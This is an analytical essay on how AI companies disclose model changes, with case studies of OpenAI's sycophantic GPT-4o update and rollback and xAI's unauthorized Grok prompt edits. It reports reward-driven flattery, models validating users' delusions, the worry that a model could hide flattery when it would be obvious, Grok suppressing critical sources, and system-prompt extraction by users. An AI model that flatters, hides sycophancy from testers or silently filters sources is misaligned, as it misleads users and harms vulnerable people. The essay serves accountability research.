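Now suppose the engineers have two changes to try. Change A makes the thumbs signal 20% of the total and the primary signal 80%. Change B lets the model use remembered details about the user, which raises the flattering answer's primary score from 0.6 to 0.7.

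| Training setup | Candid answer | Flattering answer | Higher reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.80 | 0.60 | candid |
| Change A only | 0.70 | 0.66 | candid |
| Change B only | 0.80 | 0.70 | candid |
| Both changes | 0.70 | 0.74 | flattering |

An engineer who tested A and B separately would see the candid answer win both times. The flattering answer leads by only 0.04 in the last row, but training repeats such comparisons over a great many prompts, and each one moves the model a little further towards flattery. Even without change B, the flattering answer would win if the thumbs signal made up more than 25% of the total.

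Thumbs ratings are useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But people press the button right after reading an answer, long before they find out whether the advice was good. OpenAI had already conceded in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (29 April), that it focused too much on short-term feedback. A 2023 Anthropic study, cited in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), found that preference models, which stand in for human raters, often scored a convincing answer that endorsed a user's misconception above an accurate one.

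It is less clear how much of the fault lay with the thumbs signal. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and blamed the combination of changes. It also reported that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Willison was surprised that OpenAI had collected thumbs data for a couple of years but apparently had not used it this way before. Users' preferences also influenced training in other ways. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*, citing the Wall Street Journal, describes how OpenAI showed users millions of pairs of slightly different answers and trained updates to GPT-4o on their choices.

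### Four checks before release

OpenAI then reviewed the finished candidate. The company describes four kinds of check but gives more detail about some results than others.

| Check | What it examined | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | math, coding, chat performance, personality, general usefulness | generally good |
| Expert spot checks | how the model felt in conversation | some testers felt it was slightly off |
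| Safety evaluations | mostly harm by malicious users, also answers about suicide and health | no separate result published |
| A/B test | ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage among a small number of users | users seemed to like it |

In an A/B test, a company gives some users the new version and compares their reactions with those of users on the old one. OpenAI runs this test after its safety checks, so the update had presumably passed them.

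OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy. The evaluations that could block a release tested mostly for direct harm by malicious users. A user who gets too much praise for a bad plan is neither malicious nor dissatisfied at the time. OpenAI also tested for problems such as hallucination and deception, but used those tests more to track progress than to block a launch. Its researchers were studying problems related to sycophancy, such as mirroring and emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the release process.

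The lack of a test is hard to excuse, because sycophancy was a known problem. The Model Spec already instructed models not to be sycophantic, and Georgetown Law lists two public sets of test questions for sycophancy, one of them from Anthropic. Within days of the release, VentureBeat pointed readers to syco-bench, a new benchmark by the developer Tim Duffy. Still, an existing test might not have caught this model. For instance, questions that check whether a chatbot adopts the user's political opinions could miss one that overpraises business plans.

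The remaining reviewers were expert testers, experienced model designers who talk to the new version and judge whether it behaves as it should. OpenAI calls this work "vibe checks." Some of the testers felt that the behavior was slightly off. OpenAI had to weigh these few subjective reservations against good scores and a successful A/B test. It released the update, mainly because the trial users had liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

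OpenAI trusted the A/B test too much. It had just trained the model partly on thumbs ratings, which the A/B test also counted. A model that has learned to earn approval will probably earn it from trial users too, whether or not its advice is sound. The spot checks were the only test of everyday conversation that did not depend on what users liked or on a prepared set of questions. Willison thought the biggest mistake was trusting automated evaluations and A/B tests over the spot checks.

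In OpenAI's defense, the warning was vague. Some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style, and according to the company nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during the hands-on testing. OpenAI has not disclosed how often its testers feel uneasy about updates that turn out fine, so it is unclear whether the concerns it overruled in April were routine or unusual.

### The version called HH

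Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) describe the April update in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a November 2025 New York Times article based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some of whom spoke anonymously. They report that engineers made many versions of GPT-4o for the update, each with a slightly different recipe. The company chose the handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety and tested them on some of its users. According to four employees, users preferred the answers of one version, known inside the company as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

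According to the Times, the rate at which people came back each day or week had become an important measure of success by April 2025. OpenAI's own account does not mention daily return rates, though it says A/B tests measure "usage patterns", which could include them. The Times account therefore adds a commercial side to the decision, since a chatbot that flatters its users may also bring them back.

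The two accounts also differ on what the testers objected to. OpenAI mentions a feeling that something was off. The Times reports that Model Behavior, the team in charge of ChatGPT's tone, thought HH tried too hard to prolong conversations and affirmed users extravagantly. Three employees told the paper that the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing. The two accounts could both be true if the discussion happened outside the formal test reports, and OpenAI does acknowledge that its staff had talked about the risk for some time. But OpenAI's wording suggests a much vaguer warning than the one its employees described to the Times.

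Later accounts describe a stronger warning than the Times reported. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, a summary of the Times investigation, says the team warned against the release. The Times reports that the team thought HH seemed off and that "performance metrics won out over vibes", but not that anyone formally asked to stop the launch. Neither the Times nor OpenAI published the messages, so outsiders cannot tell how firmly the team objected or who overruled it.

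In March, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders received many emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no human ever had. Altman asked some of his lieutenants to look into it. The emails cannot have been about HH, which did not reach all users until late April, so they suggest that the problem had started with earlier versions.

### Two short announcements

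OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday 25 April. Most accounts, including the first sentence of OpenAI's own explanation, give only the second date. Someone who noticed strange answers on Thursday evening and later looked up the update would have found a date that seemed to rule it out as the cause.

Altman announced the change on X on Friday: "we updated GPT-4o today! improved both intelligence and personality." Neowin's *OpenAI releases improved GPT-4o model with better intelligence and personality* (2025), published the same day, noted that OpenAI had not yet shared a change log. Aidan McLaughlin, who worked on model design at OpenAI, called the new model "super engaging" and asked for feedback.

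The official record is a single paragraph in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, dated 25 April. It lists better timing in saving memories, stronger problem-solving in science and mathematics, and "subtle changes to the way it responds" intended to make the model more proactive and better at guiding conversations. It does not mention the new reward signal, the testers' doubts or a version name. The entry for the previous update, on 27 March, is several times as long and includes the alias developers can use for the new version in the API, chatgpt-4o-latest.

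OpenAI later conceded that it had not proactively announced the update, because it expected the change to be fairly subtle, and that its release notes had contained too little information. But Altman's post had presented the new personality as an improvement, so the first admission presumably meant that OpenAI had given no advance notice and published no proper explanation. On Monday 28 April, BGR's *ChatGPT GPT-4o just got an upgrade that everyone immediately hated* (2025) complained that neither Altman nor the release notes explained what had changed. It quoted the paragraph from the notes in full, and the wording matches OpenAI's page today. Without that copy, readers would have to trust that OpenAI had not revised the entry after the complaints began.

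The update meets the definition of a silent change, even though the chief executive had posted about it. A disclosure has to tie the change to a named version and an effective date, and OpenAI gave only the date the update finished. The model was called "GPT-4o" before the update, during it and after the withdrawal. The notes contain at least six entries for changes to GPT-4o between August 2024 and 25 April 2025, so a reader cannot tell which five OpenAI counts as major updates.

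When OpenAI introduced another GPT-4o update in August 2024, it described the changes with the joke "Bug fixes and performance improvements" and said that measuring and communicating differences in behavior was still a research problem. That is a fair excuse for a vague description, but not for leaving out the version name, which requires no research to provide. Leaving it out was also normal for the industry. Abraham and Bucknall found that none of the seven companies they studied, all of which run both a chatbot and an API, disclosed which dated snapshot the chatbot used.

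### What a log would have shown

A configuration log with labelled entries might have looked like this for the days in question (a reconstruction, with question marks where the public record gives no answer):

```
before 24 April  ChatGPT  GPT-4o trial weights, versions ?
                          share of traffic: small, exact figure ?
24 April         ChatGPT  GPT-4o new weights, version ?
                          share of traffic: rising from ?
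25 April         ChatGPT  GPT-4o same weights
                          share of traffic: 100%
?                ChatGPT  system prompt, version ?
?                API      alias chatgpt-4o-latest serves ?
```

The first line would have been the earliest sign, because the log would also cover trial traffic. But if OpenAI tried a handful of versions, as the Times reports, the log would have contained an entry for each, with nothing to mark HH as the important one. OpenAI has not published the trial dates, so it is unclear how much warning the entries would have given.

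The entry for 24 April would have appeared about a day before Altman's post. It would have given the new weights a version name and the correct starting date. The log would also have shown the new version's share of traffic rising, which would have helped users make sense of each other's reports on Thursday and Friday, when some of them still had the old version.

The last two lines concern questions that the press and OpenAI's staff left open. Neowin reported that the new version was available only in ChatGPT and not yet in the API. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) told developers, in its original text of 26 April, that chatgpt-4o-latest still pointed to the most recent ChatGPT model. If both were right, the alias must have lagged behind. If The Decoder was right and Neowin wrong, companies that had built products on the alias were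 serving the sycophantic model to their own customers. A log entry for the alias would have shown which model it pointed to.

The system prompt may have changed as well as the weights. Georgetown Law quotes McLaughlin as saying that the update "originally launched with a system message that had unintended behavior effects". OpenAI does not mention a faulty system message at launch in its account of the training. With separate log entries for the weights and the prompt, outsiders would have seen that there were two possible causes, but they could not have told from the entries how much each contributed.

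None of the entries would have shown that the new model was sycophantic. A digest identifies the weights file but contains no information about how the model behaves. It changes after any retraining, whether the effect on behavior is unnoticeable or disastrous. The digests of the March weights and of HH would have looked no more alike than those of two entirely different models.

Publishing the weights would have helped only people who ran the model and asked it the right questions. OpenAI's staff had the weights, the training records and the test results, and still approved the release. Somebody has to test a model to find out how it behaves, and a log entry can at most show people when to start testing.

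In April 2025, a log entry would have gained researchers very little time. A researcher with a set of sycophancy questions could have begun testing on Thursday instead of Friday. If the new version was not in the API, she would have had to type the questions into ChatGPT by hand, without knowing whether her account had the update yet. Users began complaining right away, and on 26 April The Decoder reported Altman's admission that the model "glazes too much" (flatters excessively). With 500 million people using ChatGPT each week, users could notice a change this obvious without a log. A dated entry would have been more useful for a milder shift, of the kind that may have prompted the emails in March, because it could have gone unnoticed for much longer.

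### Entries that list tests and objections

A more ambitious log could also record how the company had reviewed each new version. On the basis of what OpenAI disclosed a week later, such an entry for 24 April might have contained these lines:

```
evaluations   math, coding, chat, personality: good
safety        passed
sycophancy    no test
A/B test      trial users liked it
objections    some expert testers: behavior slightly off
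```

The third line would have been the most useful, because a researcher who read "no test" next to "sycophancy" would have known what to try first. But companies list the tests they have run and could not list every test they have not, so the line would have appeared only if somebody had decided beforehand that every entry must cover sycophancy. OpenAI could have used the Model Spec as the checklist, stating for each rule whether it had tested the new version's compliance. The Spec already contained a rule against sycophancy, so the log would have shown the missing test on the day of the release.

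The line about objections would have helped less. "Slightly off" could refer to anything from too many emojis to dangerous medical advice. Employees later told the Times that HH was too eager to validate users. That description would have been a real warning, but OpenAI probably would not have published it in that form. Testers who know that the public will read their remarks on the day of release may word them more cautiously or make them in person, and a company that must publish every objection has a reason to ask for fewer. The internal audit trail that Ojewale and colleagues propose would be a better place for candid objections, because only authorized reviewers can read it.

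Reviews are also much harder to record than configurations. Deployment software could write a configuration entry automatically whenever a new file starts serving traffic. But a person has to judge whether a skeptical Slack message counts as an objection, and nobody can verify an evaluation score without the questions, the grading method and access to the same model.

The last of these conditions is already a problem with the evaluations that companies publish. Seven of the nine companies that Abraham and Bucknall surveyed release quantitative safety results, but outsiders cannot confirm that the model they are using is the one the company tested. OpenAI's report on GPT-5, for example, names the tested models only as gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main, without giving the dated snapshots. A configuration log could help if companies printed the digest of the tested weights in each report. Readers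 could then look up when, according to the company, those weights went into service. OpenAI published no such report for the April update, because it publicly describes its safety testing only for big new launches.

Abraham and Bucknall propose a different way to connect releases with testing. A company would have to re-evaluate a model if a change shifted its capabilities or refusals beyond a set threshold, and update its documentation if the model's answers to a large fixed set of prompts drifted too far. The second rule might well have caught HH, whose tone had changed enough for testers to notice. OpenAI would then have had to document a change, but it would still have had to recognize that change as sycophancy. Abraham and Bucknall also warn that companies may optimize for the fixed tests while their models drift in other respects.

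The greatest obstacle to a public log of tests and objections is probably legal. Georgetown Law asked in July 2025 who had approved the update, how it had scored on OpenAI's internal measures, and which internal reports had described sycophantic behavior. By November, when the Times published its investigation, OpenAI was facing five wrongful death lawsuits. Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026) reports that 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI on 12 June 2026 for its records on sycophancy and other subjects. The log would require OpenAI to publish records of this kind on the day of every release.

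## The GPT-4o prompt edit and rollback

OpenAI undid the April update in two steps. Late on Sunday 27 April 2025, it edited ChatGPT's system prompt to curb the flattery, and on Monday it began to replace the new weights with an older version. A configuration log would have been more useful for these steps than for the launch, because much of what outsiders still don't know about them is what changed and when. OpenAI never said whether the prompt had also changed at launch, or which version of the model its users got back.

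### From the first complaints to the full account

The dates below come from OpenAI's two statements, except the date of Altman's admission, which comes from The Decoder. OpenAI gives almost no times of day, so the last column counts calendar days.

| Date | Event | Days since the rollout began |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI starts to release the new weights | 0 |
| Friday 25 April | The release is complete | 1 |
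| Saturday 26 April | Press reports Altman's admission that the model "glazes too much" | 2 |
| Sunday 27 April, late | OpenAI edits the system prompt | 3 |
| Monday 28 April | OpenAI begins the rollback, which takes about 24 hours | 4 |
| Tuesday 29 April | OpenAI publishes a first statement | 5 |
| Friday 2 May | OpenAI publishes its full account | 8 |

By Monday Altman had admitted more than he did at first. Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* quotes a post in which he wrote that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" had made the personality too sycophantic and annoying. He promised some fixes that day and others during the week.

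The episode's length depends on when one starts and stops counting. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, puts it at about three and a half days, which fits the time from the end of the rollout to the start of the rollback. A paying subscriber who was among the first to get the new version and among the last to lose it would have had it for about five days. Log entries would have given the start and end times to the minute. They might also have confused people a little, since an entry in UTC would have dated the prompt edit Monday, 28 April, when it was still late Sunday evening in San Francisco.

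The rollback reached free users before paying users. On Tuesday, Altman wrote that it had begun the night before and was complete for free users, and that he hoped to finish with paying users later that day, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025). Paying users therefore still had the flattering weights for part of Tuesday. OpenAI later said it had taken its time to keep the service stable, but did not explain why free users came first. A journalist who tested a paid account that morning could have concluded that the rollback had failed. With a labelled log entry showing the share of traffic for each group, she would have known that it was still under way.

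In its statement of 29 April, OpenAI called the restored model "an earlier version". It listed better system prompts among its plans but did not mention that it had already edited the prompt on Sunday night. OpenAI officially confirmed the edit in its account of 2 May, five days after making it.

The release notes have no entry for the prompt edit either. In the entry for 29 April, OpenAI reported only that it had reverted the most recent update. That entry also links to the full account, which did not exist until 2 May, so somebody must have edited the entry later, as with the API announcement of 2023.

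### Two prompts that OpenAI did not publish

In the meantime, people who wanted to know how OpenAI had changed the prompt had to rely on a hacker who calls himself Pliny the Liberator. He posted what he said were ChatGPT's instructions before and after the change. Willison (2025) compared the two in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*. The older instructions were to adapt to the user's tone and "match the user's vibe", while the newer ones were to be direct and "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery".

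OpenAI published neither prompt and did not confirm the text. Goldman presented it as Pliny's claim in the Fortune article *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*. A chatbot that repeats its instructions can omit a line or invent one, although the newer text fits what OpenAI later said the edit was for.

Digests in a public log could have confirmed the two texts, but only if OpenAI had chosen sensibly what to hash. If a prompt contains the date or details about the user, the assembled text changes daily or from user to user, and so does its digest. OpenAI would have had to log a digest of the template with those fields left blank, and publish the rules for blanking them.

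It is also unclear how long the newer prompt stayed in use. Willison treats it as a stopgap until OpenAI finished the rollback, while Goldman describes it as the prompt that followed the rollback. They could both be right if OpenAI kept the prompt after restoring the old weights. In that case, ChatGPT in May combined an old model with a new prompt, so it differed slightly from the chatbot people had used before 24 April. Separate log entries for the model and the prompt would have shown whether this happened.

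Willison wished that OpenAI would publish its prompts, as Anthropic does, so that nobody had to extract them. Lambert would rather have a company's description of how its models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, because developers often arrive at a prompt by trial and error. He quotes Amanda Askell of Anthropic, who explains that one writes the tests first and then looks for a prompt that passes them. On this view, one can infer little about what the company wanted from a line such as "match the user's vibe". That is a fair objection to inferring intentions from a prompt, but publishing the text of each version would have resolved the dispute over whether the line was new in April.

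### Whether the prompt changed with the weights

At first, the prompt looked like the cause of the sycophancy. When Aidan McLaughlin announced the first fix, he said that the model had launched with a faulty system message and that OpenAI had since "found an antidote". Willison's post originally described the older text as the prompt that caused the sycophancy, but he later added a correction. He wrote that OpenAI had confirmed that the line about the user's vibe was not the cause, and other observers reported that it had been in the prompt for much longer.

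By 2 May OpenAI was attributing the fault to the reward signals it had used in training. It described the Sunday night prompt edit only as a quick way to reduce the harm.

The later explanation is the more convincing of the two. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI decided on Sunday to abandon the new version, which it called HH. It therefore did not wait to see how well the edited prompt worked, which suggests that it never expected the edit to be enough. Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive cited by The Decoder, argued that prompting cannot easily remove flattery once a company has fine-tuned it into a model's weights. According to VentureBeat, Joanne Jang, OpenAI's head of model behavior, told Reddit users that system prompts are too blunt a tool for something as delicate as disagreeing gracefully.

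But even if editing the system prompt did little to fix the problem, the prompt could still have helped cause it, and OpenAI's account does not explain McLaughlin's remark. In *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's account leaves open whether the system prompt had changed too. Lambert writes that OpenAI updated both the model and the prompt, but he doesn't specify whether he means the prompt at launch or the one from Sunday night.

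McLaughlin may have spoken before his colleagues had finished their investigation. Or OpenAI may have written a new prompt for the launch that made the flattery worse. The prompt may also have been old, and harmless until OpenAI combined it with the new weights. A model trained to win approval might apply an instruction to match the user's mood much more strongly than its predecessor did. In that case, McLaughlin's remark would be true even though nobody had changed the prompt.

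The log could have narrowed this down. Here is what is known about the combinations that ChatGPT served, with P1, P2 and P3 standing for different system prompts (a reconstruction, with question marks where the public record gives no answer):

```
                      weights           system prompt
before 24 April       March version     P1
from 24 April         HH                P1, or a new one, P2 ?
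from 27 April, late   HH                P3
from 28–29 April      earlier version   P3, or another ?
```

A prompt entry on 24 or 25 April would have shown that the prompt changed together with the weights. If OpenAI logged every change and there was no such entry, the prompt stayed the same, and the message McLaughlin called faulty must have been an old one. Digests of the prompt would have been enough to show whether it changed, as long as each entry named its component. Readers could also have used them to check the claim that the line about the user's vibe was much older, because if the digest had stayed the same since February, so had the text.

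To divide the blame between the two components, somebody would have to run the old and new weights with the old and new prompts on the same questions. Suppose OpenAI did write a new prompt for the launch, and a test of all four combinations gave these invented rates of flattering answers:

| | Old prompt | Launch prompt |
|---|---|---|
| March weights | 10% | 15% |
| HH | 25% | 60% |

Changing the weights alone adds 15 points and changing the prompt alone adds 5, but changing both adds 50. The other 30 points come from the combination, so there is no single correct way to divide the increase. The weights account for 15 points if they are changed first and 45 if they are changed second, with the prompt accounting for the rest. OpenAI could have run this test but has not published one.

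Outsiders had a brief chance to collect some of the same evidence. From late Sunday until the rollback began on Monday night, ChatGPT was apparently serving HH with the edited prompt. A researcher could have asked the same hundred questions on Sunday afternoon, on Monday afternoon and on Wednesday, when the restored version was running. The difference between Sunday's and Monday's answers would have measured the effect of the new wording on HH, and the difference between Monday's and Wednesday's the effect of the weights, if the prompt had stayed in place. But HH ran with the edited prompt for less than a day, and hardly anyone knew about the edit. Researchers could have learned of it in time to run the test from a log entry published immediately on Sunday night.

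### When an old digest returns

As with version 41 of Larch's prompt, the old digest would have returned with the old file. The entries for GPT-4o might have looked like this, with invented digests:

```
27 March   ChatGPT  GPT-4o weights   c7d0…19ae
24 April   ChatGPT  GPT-4o weights   4b62…f3e8
28 April   ChatGPT  GPT-4o weights   c7d0…19ae
```

Comparing the last line with the first shows that OpenAI claims to have restored, bit for bit, the file it introduced on 27 March. In reality, OpenAI wrote of "an earlier version" and "the previous GPT-4o version" and gave no name. Outsiders did not learn which version this was until November, when the Times reported that the company had gone back to one from late March, known internally as GG. In May, Lambert had wished for an official identifier for the faulty model and, without one, called it "GPT-4o-new".

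If the digest had not matched, the result would have been harder to interpret. A company might restore the old weights but store them in a different number format, or retrain them slightly to fix a small fault, and either change would produce a new digest. Readers would then have to trust a label to explain the difference. Even a matching digest covers only the weights, so the prompt, the memory feature and the filters could all differ from what they were in March.

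The more serious problem was with GG, the version OpenAI restored. The Times reports that GG was also sycophantic, and that OpenAI did not go back further because it wanted to keep GG's gains in math, science and coding. eWeek had made the connection at the time, writing that the problem seemed to stem from the 27 March update. The strange emails that alarmed Altman also arrived in March, when that update was at most five days old, so some of them probably concerned an even older version. Restoring the version before GG might therefore not have solved the problem either.

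OpenAI may have made a reasonable trade-off. GG was presumably much less flattering than HH, and many people used ChatGPT for programming. But the company told the public only that the restored version was "more balanced", which was true compared with HH, and did not mention its reasons for not going back further. With the log, a careful reader could have noticed on Monday that OpenAI was going back only one version, although its chief executive had just complained about "the last couple of" them.

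GG became the default again for hundreds of millions of people. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. The Times did not establish which version each person was using, so we can't attribute these cases to the choice of GG. They still show why it matters whether a "rollback" removes a fault or only returns users to a milder form of it.

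### Tests after the rollback

People had to test ChatGPT again to find out whether the flattery had gone. After the rollback, CNN reporter Anna Stewart asked ChatGPT whether it thought she was a god (CNN, 2025). It allowed for a metaphorical sense but said there was no evidence that any human is literally a deity.

This is only slightly reassuring. Suppose HH would have flattered her in half of all conversations and a repaired model never would. The repaired model would then be only twice as likely as HH to give one sober reply, but about a thousand times as likely (2¹⁰ = 1,024) to give ten in ten separate conversations. Ten sober replies would be real evidence, though only about a single, rather crude question.

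Steven Adler, who had led OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, agreed in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* (8 May 2025) that OpenAI should have had tests for sycophancy, but he wondered what they would have shown. He had already told Goldman that a company that trains a model not to flatter may instead teach it not to flatter "when it'll be obvious". Such a model would pass CNN's test and still flatter a user about her business plan. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety group in Berkeley, similarly wrote in a post quoted by VentureBeat that people noticed GPT-4o's sycophancy because the model was so bad at it, and that a more skillful sycophant would be harder to detect.

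Any test also needed a baseline. OpenAI had not tested HH for sycophancy before releasing it, so there was no official score to use. After Tuesday, people outside the company could no longer use HH in ChatGPT to produce their own. In 2023, researchers could compare two versions of GPT-4 because OpenAI kept both available under dated names. A log would have proved that HH existed and when it was in service, but researchers would still have needed access to the model to test it. Saving answers to a fixed set of questions while a version is still live would give researchers a baseline after it is withdrawn.

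Later studies compared GPT-4o with other models. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) describes tests for sycophancy, abuse, sabotage and self-preservation. None of the models appeared seriously misaligned, but GPT-4o was among those more willing than OpenAI's o3 to cooperate with misuse. The Times reports that in October, Common Sense Media and a team of Stanford psychiatrists found GPT-5 better at recognizing mental health problems than its predecessor, GPT-4o. These results suggest that GPT-4o still had room to improve after April, but they don't measure how much the rollback had helped.

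### The promise to announce subtle updates

In its account of 2 May, OpenAI also promised to communicate proactively about updates to the models in ChatGPT, "whether 'subtle' or not", and to explain known limitations along with the improvements. Willison was pleased that there would finally be proper release notes.

Near the end of the same document, OpenAI restates the promise more weakly, saying it will "try to communicate" even subtle changes if they can meaningfully alter how people interact with ChatGPT. This has the same problem as the word "material", because the company had judged the April update to be subtle and would again decide which changes are meaningful. Mowshowitz had complained that every two months or so the company improved the model's personality without changing its name or explaining the improvement. Under the new promise, users could expect an explanation, but OpenAI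 did not promise version names, exact times or the text of its prompts.

The Model Release Notes show that OpenAI has kept part of its promise. They record even small changes of style, such as a March 2026 update that made GPT-5.3 Instant use fewer teasers like "You'll never believe…", and some edits to system prompts. On 12 May 2025, ten days after the promise, OpenAI announced that it had changed GPT-4o's instructions so that the model would use the image tool when asked for a picture. In January 2026, it announced a prompt edit to make GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational. Neither entry includes the new wording.

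Other changes appear in the notes late or only in retrospect. On 6 June 2025 OpenAI reported that it was withdrawing a snapshot of o4-mini, a small reasoning model, because automated monitoring had found an increase in content flags. It had deployed the snapshot less than a week before, but the notes have no entry for the deployment. On 10 January 2026 the company reduced the time that GPT-5.2 Thinking spends on an answer at two of its settings, and accidentally reduced it at a third, called Extended. OpenAI disclosed this in the notes 25 days later, on 4 February, when it corrected the mistake. Until then, people who had chosen Extended for more careful answers were getting less computation than they had asked for, and had no notice to consult if they suspected it. A log entry for the setting would have appeared on 10 January, even though nobody at OpenAI intended the change, because software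 could have written it automatically.

The separate notices for developers can be very short. OpenAI's *Changelog* entry for 6 August 2026 reports an update to the alias chat-latest, which points to the newest model in ChatGPT for subscribers, but does not name the snapshot behind it. There is a separate dispute, about what a model name means, over whether OpenAI kept its promise when it began to reroute some ChatGPT messages to other models.

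The release notes are least informative about the fixes OpenAI had promised for GPT-4o itself. On 29 April 2025, Altman wrote that more changes to the model's personality were coming and that he would share details within days. The notes also mention further work on the model. But the only later change to GPT-4o they list is the edit about the image tool, although the model remained the default until August and stayed available in ChatGPT until 13 February 2026. OpenAI either never released the other fixes or released them without an entry in the notes.

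## The unauthorized Grok prompt edits of February and May 2025

xAI said that unauthorized edits to the system prompt caused Grok's misbehavior in February and May 2025. The February edit told Grok to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. The May edit made it bring up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about baseball or television. OpenAI, by contrast, changed GPT-4o deliberately and then decided how much to disclose. The Grok episodes are a harder test for a configuration log, because a person who gets around a company's review may also get around its log.

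### An instruction about Musk and Trump

xAI released its model Grok 3 in the week of 17 February 2025. Musk had promised a "maximally truth-seeking" chatbot, and within days it was embarrassing him. When users asked who in the United States deserved the death penalty, it named Trump, and in some answers Musk. xAI quickly added a line to the prompt that stopped Grok from commenting on death penalty cases, according to The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025), and said that a permanent fix would follow. Grok also called Musk the biggest spreader of misinformation.

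On 23 February, users found a second line that protected the two men. According to eWeek, somebody asked Grok to "print out all instructions" it followed when answering "Who is the biggest disinformation spreader on X?" The list included an order to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". A user called Wyatt Walls posted screenshots. In a post that Latin Times (2025) reproduces, he explained that the line came from the part of the prompt about search results.

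Chatbots sometimes invent instructions when people ask for them, but xAI confirmed this one the same day. Igor Babuschkin, a cofounder who led its engineering, said that an employee had added the line, thinking it would help, "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". He also said that Musk had nothing to do with it and that xAI removed the line as soon as people pointed it out (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results saying*). He added that the employee had come from OpenAI and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet".

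Babuschkin's view that the episode showed the system worked because xAI let users see its prompts was generous. The Decoder notes that the same prompt included an instruction never to display it, which Babuschkin described as a precaution against Grok including it in answers by accident. He had also posted that xAI deliberately did not protect its prompts, but that post was gone by July, so Willison had to rely on a screenshot of it in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*.

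Users who extract a prompt get the current text but not its history. A full-text log of Grok's prompt might have contained these entries (a reconstruction, with a question mark where the public record gives no answer):

```
by 22 February  added    do not comment on who deserves
                         the death penalty
?               added    ignore sources that say Musk or
                         Trump spread misinformation
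23 February     removed  the line about sources
```

The log would mainly have added the date the line was added to the prompt. If the line was new with Grok 3, it was in use for less than a week, but outsiders can't tell whether it was five days or five hours. With a log, they would also have had less need to extract the line. It removed sources from Grok's answers, and a user who asked about misinformation had no way to see which sources were missing. An edit like this could go unnoticed for months if nobody thought to ask Grok for its instructions.

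Even with the full text, readers could not have told that xAI had approved one of these additions and not the other. Both spared Musk and Trump an awkward answer. The resemblance makes Babuschkin's story of a well-meaning employee somewhat more believable, since the employee could have modeled the second line on the first. The meaning of "unauthorized" is less clear. VentureBeat reported that Benjamin De Kraker, a former xAI engineer, publicly asked whether people could change the prompt without review. The Decoder, however, reports that reviewers missed the edit before a larger update went live, which would mean that the edit did go through xAI's review.

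The removal seems to have worked. When Fortune asked Grok the question for Nolan's article of 24 February, Grok replied that Musk does amplify disinformation. But by 13 April, The Decoder found that both Grok 2 and Grok 3 called the biggest spreader of misinformation difficult to identify, even when it rephrased the question. According to xAI, the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suspected fine-tuning or some other hidden control, which is possible, but Grok also searches the web, and the results may have changed after weeks of press coverage. A log covering weights, filters and tools as well as prompts would have shown whether xAI had changed any of them in those seven weeks.

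### Grok's replies on 14 May

The May edit affected a different product, the version of Grok built into X, the social network that Musk also owns. xAI had integrated Grok into X on 7 March 2025, according to *Asking Grok* (2026), a study of 169,137 exchanges with the bot. Users could mention Grok under a post and receive a public reply, and many used it to check facts or settle arguments.

On Wednesday 14 May, Grok began answering unrelated questions with comments about South Africa. NZCity's *For hours, chatbot Grok wanted to talk about a 'white genocide'* (2025), reposted from the Australian broadcaster ABC, reports that a baseball account asked for a player's statistics and four minutes later got a reply about farm murders and the anti-apartheid song "Kill the Boer". Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, sent Grok a photo from a dog show and asked, "is this true?"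 Grok replied that the claim of white genocide was highly controversial. Musk had often promoted that claim, which courts, journalists and human rights groups have widely disputed.

Golbeck noticed that the replies kept making nearly identical points, although a chatbot's answers normally vary. She told the Associated Press (in Newsday, 2025) that somebody seemed to have hard-coded the response and made a mistake, so that it came up far more often than intended. According to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, two computer scientists interviewed by 404 Media suspected that someone had edited the system prompt, because that is the quickest way to change a bot if one does not care about side effects.

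The replies stopped within hours, and someone deleted many of them. xAI ignored reporters' questions until late on Thursday, when it posted a statement on X. The company said someone had made "an unauthorized modification" to the reply bot's prompt, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. It also admitted that its review process for prompt changes "was circumvented in this incident". VentureBeat, which printed the statement, noted that xAI did not explain exactly what had changed or how the edit got past review.

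The deletions make it hard to judge how many people the edit affected. Wiggers (2025), in *xAI blames Grok’s obsession with white genocide on an ‘unauthorized modification’*, reported strange replies to dozens of posts, while VentureBeat wrote that they appeared in nearly every thread. *Asking Grok* covers the period but excludes exchanges in which the researchers could not retrieve one of the posts, so it can't settle the question. A log could not have restored the replies, but a labelled entry giving the new prompt's share of traffic would have shown whether the prompt applied to every conversation.

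### The timeline in UTC

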